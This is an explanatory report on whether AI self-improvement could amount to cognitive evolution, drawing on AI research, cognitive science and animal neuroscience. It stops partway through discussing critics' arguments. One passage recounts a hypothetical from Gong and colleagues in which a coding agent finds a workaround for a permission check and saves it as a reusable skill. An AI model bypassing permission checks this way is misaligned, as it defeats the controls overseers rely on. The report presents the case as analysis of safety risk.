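# Could a general-purpose AI system evolve cognitively by improving itself, and what would its architecture need?

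## What in an AI system can change, and who changes it

A general-purpose AI system is a computer system that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming or analysing data, without its makers rebuilding it for each one. Most such systems are now built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a given text. These systems also do part of the work of building AI, including writing code, generating training data and helping to develop the models that will replace them. Self-improvement is a lasting change for the better that a system wholly or largely makes to itself or its successor. It can lead to capability growth, meaning that the system performs better, faster or more widely. People disagree on whether it could also lead to cognitive evolution, a lasting change in the system's representations or flow of information that changes what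 it can learn next. The answer depends largely on which part of the system changes and who changes it.

### The parts of a present-day system

The system's central part is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input (such as a page of text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). The network architecture is the choice of operations and how they are connected, which engineers normally settle before training starts. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that store what the network has learned. The training procedure is the method for adjusting the weights, including the data and the rule for scoring the network's outputs.

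Training usually begins with random weights. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training procedure then calculates an error, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the correct word. It works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Over trillions of words, these small changes produce a model that writes fluently and has absorbed many facts. Later stages adjust the weights in a similar way but use a different score: the model attempts tasks, and the procedure shifts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. After that, most developers keep the weights fixed while people use the model, so conversations don't change them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an exception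 called "test-time training", in which a system updates its weights during use, based on the current query or session.

The other parts lie outside the network. The context is the text the model reads as it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Stored notes are files that the system writes in one session and can read back into its context in another. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, the model becomes an agent, a system that acts, observes the result and acts again until it meets some stopping condition. The verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person, decides whether an answer is right or a change is an improvement. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checkers with a guarantee of soundness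 and call the others judges, but this report uses the wider sense because every kind of self-improvement needs something in that role.

### Five changes, from shallow to deep

The shallowest change is a model's revision of its own answer. The model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, a loop that the Self-Refine method helped to establish in 2023. Only the text in the context changes. Someone may save the better answer, but the system is unchanged once the session ends, so it will tend to make the same mistakes in its next first draft.

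An agent can make a lasting change to its own behavior by saving a file. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, imagine two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the workaround again in later jobs. Its weights haven't changed, but the new behavior lasts as long as the file does. If developers later train a model on records of those jobs, the shortcut may also end up in that model's weights.

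An agent can also edit its scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, modifies its own agent program, tests the modified versions, and keeps an archive of varied ones from which later rounds can branch. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the lasting product here is a new version of the agent, which takes part in the next round. These edits affect every later task that runs through the scaffold. An engineer can easily read the changed lines, undo them, or put a different model inside the same program.

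Training a model on its own outputs changes its weights but not the layout of the network. Developers have the model attempt a large set of problems, then train it on the attempts that pass a verifier. The resulting change is spread over billions of numbers, so nobody can read it as they could a note or a line of code, and it stays with the model in every scaffold. Chen and colleagues observe that its value depends on the quality of the signal the model generated.

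The deepest change in this order occurs when an AI system designs a successor's network architecture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places such designs, along with better chips and better methods for adjusting weights, under the narrowest meaning of recursive self-improvement. Yet the designer may not change. Its old weights often do not fit the new architecture, so developers usually have to train the successor from scratch, and the designer passes on a design. "Self" is therefore used loosely here. *From AGI to ASI* gives the word a purely structural sense and accepts "auto-improvement" as an equally good term. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more modest description, "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

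The depth of a change, in this sense, is a poor guide to how much it matters. Gong and colleagues describe self-improving systems by how long an update lasts, how much of the system can change, and how much of the process the system runs without outside help. They stress that these three properties need not rise together and are not levels of intelligence. A new tool in the scaffold could let the system do a whole new class of tasks, while a new layout might only make the same model cheaper to run.

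### Modification, improvement and recursion

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to itself, good or bad. An agent that saves a false note, for example, has modified itself for the worse. Self-improvement is a change that lasts and that helps, as measured by some verifier. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement more loosely, so that a better output also counts. Under the stricter definition, a revised answer that is lost when the session ends does not count. Chen and colleagues also cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse by revising them.

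Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing further improvements. Gong and colleagues have a notation that helps to locate it. They write the lasting state of a system at round *t* as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

where *B* is the computing substrate, *A* the stored artefacts such as notes, skills, tools and workflows, and *θ* the weights. In each round an updater *U* uses recent experience to propose candidate changes, an evaluator *J* guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen one, which gives the next state. The updater belongs to what one may call the improver, the part or procedure that proposes and installs changes; *J* is the verifier. A system can run this cycle for a long time, altering *A* and *θ* at every turn, while *U* and *J* stay exactly as their designers left them. The question that *A Survey on Self-Improving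 Test-Time Intelligence* uses to pick out the recursive cases is whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes in part, since the modified agent joins the next cycle, but such systems may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and judging modifications.

When one model both does the work and proposes the changes, the system being changed is hard to separate from the updater, because changing the model's weights changes both. This makes the process recursive in a minimal sense. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a distinction by Duan and colleagues between structural and effective recursion. Recursion is structural if an inherited revision controls a later round of improvement. It is effective only if the revision leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. A system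 can easily have structural recursion without effective recursion.

People and automated systems usually share the work of changing an AI system. Chen and colleagues sort methods into three groups: those in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic signal selects changes while people audit the results and control deployment, and those in which the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in their survey belong to the second group. However, the survey samples public papers, 74% of them from 2026, so it covers work inside AI companies only as far as the companies publish it. Chen and colleagues also repeat Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. Models may therefore write most of the code while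 people still do most of the work of directing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that recursive improvement can involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and hardware together, and that a claim that it is autonomous has to specify how much people do, and where.

### Two senses of "architecture"

Machine-learning engineers mostly use "architecture" to mean the design of a neural network. Cognitive scientists use "cognitive architecture" to mean the fixed structures of a whole mind or agent, such as its memories and means of control, within which learning takes place. The idea owes most to Allen Newell, an American pioneer of AI and cognitive psychology, who in 1990 argued for unified theories of cognition built around such structures. Soar, a program he developed with John Laird and others, has a working memory, a long-term store of if-then rules and a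 cycle for deciding what to do next. Learning adds rules to the store but does not change the cycle.

The two architectures can change separately. Engineers might replace one operation in a network with an equivalent that needs less computation and leave the agent's memory and control as they were. An agent might also edit its scaffold so that it keeps a long-term memory and checks each plan before acting. The network would stay the same, but the agent as a whole would have a new cognitive architecture. An edited scaffold could therefore change what kind of mind a system has more deeply than a redesigned network would, contrary to the order of depth above.

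Newell's idea is also harder to apply to systems that rewrite themselves. If the architecture is whatever stays fixed during learning, then a memory or control cycle that the system can revise is part of what it learns, and only whatever governs the revising counts as architecture. A system in which nothing stayed fixed would have no architecture in Newell's sense, and it is hard to see what would keep its learning coherent.

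### From Turing to the "bootstrap fallacy"

In a lecture of February 1947, before any machine existed on which to test the idea, Alan Turing described a computer that could sometimes modify its own programs (printed in *The Essential Turing*, 2004). After a time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still produced the results its designers had wanted, only much more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learned much from a teacher but added much more through independent work, and he felt obliged to regard such a machine as showing intelligence. He also expected computers to take over their programmers' work, one technique at a time, as each became routine. But he said that self-modification, though it gave a machine a way to learn from experience, did not by itself "get us very far", because the machine would also need contact with human beings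 to adapt to their standards.

In 1950 Turing estimated that sixty people, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, might write an adult mind in fifty years. To save work, he proposed programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He regarded mechanism and writing as almost the same thing, which is literally true in a computer that stores its program in the same memory as its data. A pupil who fills in the sheets can therefore also change the mechanism, so the proposal is less cautious than it first seems next to his 1947 picture.

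Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He divides any improving process into an improver and the content base it acts on. He calls human culture weakly self-improving because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content base also increase the improver's intelligence. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as a growing capacity to improve, not merely better results on tasks. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an optimising compiler, which turns code into faster machine instructions. It can make many improvements, but it applies a limited set of rigid routines and stops when it has used up the opportunities they reveal.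 He denies that this is self-improvement at all. He also warns that seed AI is not a shortcut to intelligence, because the method yields nothing until the system has some intelligence to apply to itself.

Many researchers thought even this was too much to expect. By 2007, according to Hall's *Self-improving AI*, the belief that a machine could learn to improve itself without limit was dismissed as the "bootstrap fallacy". Critics pointed to decades of attempts that followed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name and listed self-improvement among the topics to study. The learning programs had all stopped making progress. Those that learned from experience could not get beyond a predefined area, and those that were general "learned" only because people programmed them. Critics most often cited Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts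 and rules of thumb. Hall finds this ironic because these programs had come closest to the goal.

Hall makes two further arguments for the charge. The first is that no known animal does what the optimists propose. Chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI, and humans also grow up into a stable understanding of the world without runaway self-improvement. The second is that any learner needs an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer one generalisation to another. Stronger assumptions speed up learning but narrow its range, so a learner fast enough to be useful must be limited in what it can learn.

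Hall nevertheless sides with the optimists. He argues that the reasoning behind the charge implies evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, which it did not. He finds the example of the scientific community most compelling. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but the community as a whole can search among many sets of assumptions, and there seems to be no upper bound on what it can learn. A machine that matched a human mind could in principle be copied to form such a community, so he concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible. He expects it to start slowly, partly because he thought early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, a prediction that now looks wrong.

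The example of science supports Hall's argument less than he suggests. Science has advanced for a few centuries without a visible ceiling, but there may still be one. Science is also a case of what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, in which knowledge grows while brains stay the same. If Hall is right, a fixed kind of mind could keep learning indefinitely, and its capability could grow without limit and without cognitive evolution. Hall himself accepts something close to this, that if human intelligence is already universal in his sense, machines will differ from people in speed and capacity but not in kind.

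Opinion today is divided in a similar way. Some people think self-improvement only refines the pattern recognition and optimisation a system already performs, however many rounds it goes through. Others think a system that changes its own representations, memory or way of learning could become a different kind of mind, able to learn things its earlier form could not.

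## What would count as cognitive evolution

Testing either view requires first deciding what would make a mind different in kind. The word "evolve" is little help here, because people use it for any change over time, for Darwinian change in a population, and for a reorganisation that makes new kinds of cognition possible.

### Three meanings of "evolve"

In its loosest sense, "evolution" means any change. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes notes in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* that "cultural evolution" sometimes means only change over time in something that varies between human groups. By that standard, an AI system evolves whenever its makers update it, so the claim that it could evolve is true but uninteresting.

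Darwinian evolution is much more demanding. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, workings and behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so fitness is heritable.

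While these conditions hold, the population will evolve. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and individuals need not compete for anything scarce. Selection doesn't even require living things. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a simple mixture of chemicals. Copying errors produced mutants, and those that the enzyme copied faster took over. With a chemical present that slowed copying, one mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original type in 4.1.

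A single system cannot evolve in this sense because it is not a population, but its parts might. Lewontin treats tissue repair and tumours as natural selection among the cells of one body, and an agent's stored skills could meet the conditions if the agent kept copying and varying the ones that worked. An archive of self-rewriting agents comes closer to meeting them. Ordinary training does not meet them, because it keeps one set of weights and corrects it. The conditions also do not require any change in cognition, so a population of agents could evolve towards lower running costs while its members went on thinking in the same way.

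The remaining meaning is reorganisation, which a single system could undergo and which is the relevant sense in the dispute over self-improvement. The most careful account of reorganisation concerns animals.

### Transitions in animal nervous systems

*Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) starts from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's argument that a few events in the history of life changed what could evolve afterwards. Selection may have favoured chromosomes, for example, because linked genes are copied together and so conflict less. Chromosomes later allowed organisms to build networks of genes that would have been impossible with separate replicators.

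Most attempts to apply this idea to minds mark each transition by a new ability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a tower with four levels: creatures that adapt only by natural selection, creatures that also learn by conditioning, creatures that try out actions in an internal model, and creatures that have language as well. Barron and colleagues worry that such lists are biased towards whatever humans find impressive. They also argue that if a new ability was useful at once, ordinary selection explains it and no special category is needed, but if it was useful only to distant descendants, selection can't explain it, because a trait isn't selected for benefits that come much later.

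They therefore define a transition by structure, as a change in a nervous system's computational architecture that changes what its descendants can evolve. Computational architecture here means the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow available to a brain. Control flow is the way information moves through the system and one process comes to direct another. This sense of "architecture" is much closer to the cognitive scientist's than to the engineer's. They propose five types of transition.

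A hydra has a *decentralised* architecture. It has a nerve net but no brain, and its sensors act on nearby muscles through local connections. Signals travel through the net faster than chemicals diffuse, so a larger body can coordinate itself. Such a system can get used to a repeated stimulus or become more sensitive to it, and researchers have reported simple learning by association in sea anemones.

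Flatworms and nematodes have a *centralised* architecture. Information flows mostly one way, from the senses through a brain in the head to the body. Because the signals meet in one place, the animal can combine different senses, generalise from one case to another and learn that a cue matters only in a certain context.

Insects have a *recurrent* architecture, in which later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. Feedback also supports selective attention and a rudimentary ability to predict the consequences of the insect's own movements.

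Vertebrates and cephalopods have what Barron and colleagues call a *laminated* architecture, in which several recurrent systems process the same information in parallel and influence one another. In mammals, one set of loops identifies a goal while another refines the movements needed to reach it. With practice, control of a skill shifts partly from the cortex to the cerebellum. Parallel systems can model the effects of an action over different lengths of time. They also make new functions easier to evolve, because a spare pathway can acquire a new function while the others continue to perform the old one.

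The last type is *reflective*, and Barron and colleagues' example is the human brain. In computer science, reflection is a program's ability to read and change its own code. A reflective brain can represent its own control flow and use that representation to change it, so a person can learn a better way to approach a problem as well as its solution. Language lets people pass such procedures to each other as instructions. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary stored-program computers are also reflective, although self-modifying code is rare. Reflection is therefore easy to build into a machine. Desktop computers have had it for decades without becoming minds, so we can infer from an architecture at most what has become possible.

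Barron and colleagues argue that each transition began as a way of doing the same things with fewer resources. For example, linking ten sense organs directly to one another would require 45 connections, while linking each to a central hub would require ten. Similarly, a recurrent network can send a signal round the same small circuit several times, where a feed-forward network would need extra layers and the energy to run them. The animal may have gained no new ability at first, but the transition changed which abilities its descendants could evolve. However, a centralised brain is more vulnerable to damage, and recurrent networks are harder to train. Barron and colleagues call the transitions cumulative but not progressive, meaning that later ones build on earlier ones without making the animal better.

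Barron and colleagues acknowledge that the history in this account is speculative, since brains do not fossilise. The link between architecture and ability rests largely on comparisons of living animals, and a bee differs from a worm in many ways besides its control flow. But the definition doesn't depend on the history, and Barron and colleagues suggest that it could apply to other information-processing systems. Boyd (2024), in *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture*, applies it to brain organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown from human cells. Because organoids develop in ways that can make comparison with an adult human brain misleading, Boyd proposes looking at how information flows through one to infer which capacities are worth testing for. The same approach suits AI systems, which resemble human brains even less.

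Barron and colleagues ask what a lineage can evolve, but for a single system the question has to be what it can learn.

### Change within one mind

Developmental psychologists have studied that question in children. In *Précis of Beyond modularity*, Karmiloff-Smith (1994) argues that a fundamental part of human development is representational redescription, the process by which information already in a cognitive system becomes explicit knowledge *to* that system.

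*Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) explains the idea with one of Karmiloff-Smith's examples. In French, "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". A young child uses the phrase correctly for both. Later the same child may say "un de mouchoir" for "one handkerchief", which is wrong but separates the two meanings. Later still the error disappears and the child sounds just as before. On Karmiloff-Smith's account, though, the speech now rests on different representations, which the child can reflect on and use to keep track of things through a whole story. A test that scored only correct phrases would show a temporary decline followed by a return to the starting point.

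Karmiloff-Smith held that redescription is driven by success rather than failure, because children redescribe what they have already mastered. The commentary *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* adds that they then redescribe the redescriptions, which gives them several levels of representation and lets them choose the one that suits the task. Standard neural network training, by contrast, changes the weights to reduce an error and changes them little once the error is small. In 1987 McClelland presented a network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down and went through much the same stages as children do. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had modelled the implicit knowledge but left out the redescription.

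McClelland reports a partial answer from work with Andrew Lampinen. They used a pattern of activity in one network to set the connection strengths of another, so that the system could operate on the second network's knowledge. The system learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into a pattern for losing it, and could then do the same for games on which it had not practised the conversion. But Lampinen, rather than the system, had arranged all this. In 2021 McClelland thought no existing network architecture captured a learner that starts the process itself.

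Carassa and Tirassa object that redescription concerns how a system uses its knowledge rather than how it represents that knowledge. They may be right, in which case redescription changes which other processes can access the child's knowledge of "un", but not the knowledge itself. That would still be a lasting change in the flow of information, and so a candidate for cognitive evolution.

Susan Carey's account of how children learn to count, set out in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), involves new representations more directly. Carey argues that infants can keep track of up to three or four separate objects and can judge roughly which of two larger groups has more, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Toddlers learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as little more than a rhyme, then work out over many months what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point they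 realise that each word further along the list stands for a set with one more object in it. The list then lets them represent exact numbers, including ones they have never encountered as a collection of objects. Carey regards this as a real increase in what the child can think. Her interpretation is contested, because the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that anyone could learn a concept they could not already express.

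Heyes extends the idea from single minds to cultures. She calls what people think, such as their beliefs and techniques, "grist", and the mechanisms they think with "mills". She distinguishes mills by the information they process and the computations and representations they use. Most accounts of culture deal with grist, but Heyes argues that culture also builds mills. Her clearest case is literacy. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading. Yet literate people have a dedicated mechanism for reading, which they acquired through months or years of being taught and corrected.

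Heyes makes the same claim about imitation, language and the ability to attribute thoughts to other people, where it is much more controversial. An imaging study, *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?*, found that people's brain activity differed according to whether they had learned a sequence of actions from a human hand or from a non-social demonstration or text. The study treats this as evidence against Heyes, arguing that a single mechanism for all learning should produce no such difference. But a difference in adult brain activity could come from genes or upbringing, and Heyes herself describes imitation as a specialised mechanism that people acquire. The literacy example does not depend on how this dispute is settled.

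### Four tests

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any change to a system:

1. *Performance.* Does it do better at something?
2. *Units.* Does it have new representations that its other processes can use as building blocks?
3. *Flow.* Does information now reach processes that it did not reach before, or reach them at a different stage?
4. *Range.* Has there been a change in what it can learn next?

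Cognitive evolution requires a lasting change that passes the test of range because units or flow have changed. Better performance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Barron and colleagues describe transitions that may have brought no new ability at first, and Karmiloff-Smith's French child gets worse before returning to the same level. The range may also shrink in some directions, because new forms of organisation close off possibilities as well as opening them. The definition therefore requires the range to change, but not to grow.

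The test of range can be made more exact. Let $R_b(S)$ be the set of tasks that a system in state $S$ can come to perform with a learning budget $b$, which counts the examples it sees and the computing steps it takes. A change from $S$ to $S'$ passes if

$$R_b(S') \neq R_b(S)$$

for some budget the system could realistically have. With an AI system, researchers can check this fairly directly. They can keep a copy from before the change, give both versions the same lessons in something unfamiliar, and compare what each has learned. Nobody can do that with a child.

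Taken literally, though, the formula is too easy to satisfy, because nearly everything a system learns makes something else easier to learn. A person who memorises a list of Latin words, for example, will read a Latin poem faster. The new tasks should therefore lie well outside the material that produced the change. Someone who has learned to read can study chemistry from a book, although the reading lessons contained no chemistry. Since tasks can be more or less distant from the original material, cognitive evolution is a matter of degree.

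The table applies the tests to five changes.

| Change | Performance | Units | Flow | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer gets a faster chip | Better | Same | Same | Same |
| A chess engine searches deeper | Usually better | Same | Same | Same |
| A child learns to count | Better | New | Probably changed | Changed |
| An adult learns to read | Better | New | Changed | Changed |
| A language model learns to reason at length | Better on many tasks | Unknown | Changed in part | In dispute |

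The faster chip fails the test of range only because the budget is measured in steps rather than hours. The chip lets a system learn more in a given time, but the system could have learned the same things by running longer on the slower one.

A chess engine that looks further ahead repeats the same operations on more positions and keeps nothing afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force search with more computing power fails in virtually every serious domain, including chess, and that progress in chess came from searching more efficiently, with better estimates of how good a position is. DeepMind's AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own searches, so it judges positions better before it searches again. That change lasts and may well involve new representations, but it doesn't obviously help the program learn anything except the game it is playing.

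Learning to count would qualify as cognitive evolution if Carey is right. The child gains exact numbers as units, which make it possible to learn arithmetic. The flow of information probably changes too, because the memorised list of number words now connects to the child's ability to track objects.

Learning to read is the clearest case in the table. An adult learner already has a mature brain, a spoken language and many concepts, so growing up can't explain the change. Lessons supply new units, such as letters and their sounds, and connect marks on a page to speech and meaning. Afterwards the person can learn from what other people have written. If an AI system changed itself to the same extent, it would be reasonable to say that it had evolved cognitively, even though an adult who learns to read does not become a different kind of creature.

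Language models trained to reason are the hard case. Developers train them to write many intermediate steps before answering, and reward the attempts that end in a correct answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its own input, so an early result can shape later steps, loosely as in a recurrent brain. Language models already had this loop before anyone trained them to reason, but the training teaches them to use it longer and better, for example by checking their work and going back when a step fails. That habit is stored in the weights, so the change in flow is real, if modest. It is harder to say whether the range changes. The training might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already have found in a reasonable number of attempts, or it might bring new ones within reach. Even new solutions wouldn't show that the model has become better at learning unfamiliar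 subjects. Since most models have fixed weights once people are using them, "what it can learn next" has to mean either what it can pick up from the text in its context or what further training can teach it.

### Whether enough scale is a change of kind

One objection is that these verdicts give too little weight to scale. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year, because each year chips improve by a factor of about 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become three times as efficient. Ten more years of that growth would multiply computing power by ten billion, so for every copy of a model that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. In the paper's view, if millions or billions of human-level systems each ran far faster than a person, it would be hard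 to deny that this was a leap to superintelligence, even if no individual system had risen above human level.

This is a good argument about capability but a weaker one about cognitive evolution. A billion copies working in isolation would still be minds of the old kind. If they divided up problems and built on each other's results, information would flow in ways that it could not within one copy, and the group might pass all four tests while none of its members did. In that case the group would pass because of its new organisation, although only scale would have made that organisation possible.

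Animal brains show the same separation. The prefrontal cortex expanded in mammals, and Barron and colleagues credit this with better abstraction, more complex sequences of behaviour and better prediction of the results of actions. They still do not count it as a transition, because the architecture remained laminated. Anyone who thinks that enough scale is itself a change of kind could fairly question this. The gains sound at least as large as some that they attribute to a new architecture, and the range of things a mammal can learn presumably changed as well. Either the expansion changed the flow of information more than the term "laminated" suggests, or the boundary between a larger version of an architecture and a new one depends partly on how coarsely we describe a brain.

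Theoretical computer science has a similar puzzle about whether two machines differ in kind. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. However many states it has, brackets can be nested too deeply for it to check that every one closes. A Turing machine, which can write to an unlimited memory and read it back, handles any depth with one short program. Every real computer has limited memory, so it is strictly a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. But its organisation lets one short rule cover every depth its memory allows. A learner can find that rule, whereas it would never find a separate rule for each depth. The difference lies more in what is reachable (what a system can find with the time and data it has) than in what is expressible (what it could represent in principle).

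Another version of the argument from scale relies on evidence that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as developers made language models larger, with scores staying near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rising steeply. *From AGI to ASI* cites analyses, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), which suggest that at least some of these jumps are artefacts of the measure. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the grader gives credit only if all ten are right, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its expected score is then $p^{10}$, which is about 3% when $p$ is 0.7, 35% when $p$ is 0.9, and 90% when $p$ is 0.99. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden jump unless the grader gives credit for each step.

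This shows that scores can jump without a jump in the system, but it doesn't rule out a change inside. Smooth curves are just as inconclusive, since according to Barron and colleagues a transition need not immediately alter what an animal can do. The all-or-nothing score also matters in practice, because a bridge design with one wrong step may be useless. So a sudden rise can reflect a real change in what the system is good for without being evidence of a new kind of mind. To look for a new kind of mind, researchers would have to examine the system's representations and what it can learn.

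### The comparison with human evolution

*From AGI to ASI* compares the ways in which AI systems could improve their successors with three processes that made humans more capable.

*Genetic* improvement, in the paper's terms, changes code and designs, including network architectures and chips. These limit how intelligent a system could become with ideal data and computing power, much as genes do for an animal. *Memetic* improvement corresponds to culture and works through anything a system produces that saves effort later, such as a proof, a software tool or a note. Developers can also train the next model on such products. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in this way while its design stayed the same. *Cooperative* improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists free up resources, which the group can use for growth and further specialisation. In the paper's example, Einstein could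 not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant textbook.

They acknowledge some differences between humans and AI systems. Human genes change slowly, so culture and cooperation account for most of our recent progress, whereas an AI system's code can be rewritten quickly and in detail. Genetic improvement may therefore matter much more for AI than it has for *Homo sapiens*. Cooperation may matter less, at least for now, because the specialists in today's groups of AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and the groups tend to gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation.

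The comparison also fails because engineers can choose a change for what it will make possible later, and evolution cannot. Barron and colleagues therefore have to explain every transition by some immediate saving. Engineers, and perhaps an AI system with a say in its successor's design, could accept a worse system this year to get one that learns more next year. They might therefore reasonably pursue a transition that evolution could reach only by luck.

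Inheritance also works differently in machines. A child is born with its parents' genes but none of their learning, whereas a developer can start a new model from a copy of the old one's weights, which hold everything the old model learned. This blurs the distinction between genes and culture, which is fairly clear in humans.

The three categories also don't match the four tests. A design for a faster chip counts as genetic improvement but leaves a system's way of thinking unchanged. Writing, a cultural product, gave people a new mechanism of thought without changing their genes. A set of notes could in principle do the same for an AI system.

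## The argument that self-improvement only refines pattern recognition

Many critics would deny that notes, or anything else an AI system makes for itself, could give it a new mechanism of thought. They think a system that works on itself gets better at what it already does and nothing more. Put as carefully as possible, the argument has four steps:

1. Current AI systems work by statistical pattern recognition.
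2. When they improve themselves, they optimise towards a given objective over a given set of possible functions.
3. Optimisation of this kind only selects from what the set already contains.
4. So no new kind of cognition can result, however many rounds the process runs.

Critics usually defend only part of this argument. Bui's *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) argues mainly for the first step. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the latest version of a long-running case that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, which is mostly relevant to the second step. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) defends the third.

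Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covers a Chinese proposal for AI systems that would create their own successors. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, responds that self-improving systems are decades old, and that recursive ones would need better training, better hardware and testing in the real world. Unlike the argument that self-improvement only refines pattern recognition, his objections concern practical limits. If engineers overcame those limits, nothing he says would rule out a new kind of cognition.

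### What "pattern recognition" excludes

Bui describes a neural network as a static function approximator. Only the learning algorithm adjusts the model, which stays fixed once the algorithm has finished. What people take for thinking is therefore "very sophisticated pattern matching" that interpolates between examples and can't go beyond them.

This is a fair description of a model with fixed weights, apart from the claim about going beyond examples, which needs evidence. It fits self-improving systems less well, because the model supplies part of the algorithm when it chooses the practice problems, writes the training examples or rewrites the training code, as it may do in such systems. Bui also makes an exception for models that keep updating during use, and complains that current networks cannot restructure themselves. These points come closer to describing what cognitive evolution would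 require than to proving it impossible.

In the narrow sense, pattern recognition means recognising that a new case resembles stored ones. Some trained networks do more than that. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 plus 3 makes 2. The training data contained about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those and failed on the rest, but after much longer training it got nearly all of the others right too. The researchers examined its internal workings and found that it represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by combining rotations. Arithmetic on a clock is unusually regular, so this is weak evidence about how a large language model reasons in general, but it shows that purely statistical training can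 produce a procedure that works on unseen cases, not just stored resemblances.

In the wide sense, pattern recognition covers any ability that a system acquires by adjusting itself to fit data. Language models certainly acquire abilities this way, and people very probably do too. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on 363 articles, argues that human cognition is also statistical, associative and approximate. People rely on rules of thumb, distort their memories and often cannot explain their own decisions. The review responds to the "stochastic parrot" argument, which holds that a language model strings words together by likelihood without grasping what they mean. Tremblay and colleagues reply that critics who argue this way compare the machine with an ideal reasoner that no human resembles.

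They accept that humans and machines differ in embodiment, in intentionality (the way thoughts are about things) and in conscious experience. The parallels they draw are also looser than they might seem, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Shared biases are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. In their review, they also class GPT-4 as narrow AI that works "without genuine understanding", which is hard to reconcile with their main thesis.

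However, a much weaker claim is enough to answer premise 1. If human minds are largely statistical and can still learn to count and read, then being a pattern recogniser does not prevent a mind from reorganising itself. A critic who wants to keep the premise has to explain what human learning has that statistical learning lacks, rather than just repeat that human learning is more than pattern recognition.

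### A given objective and a given set

The second premise is easiest to assess for ordinary training, which can be written as

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

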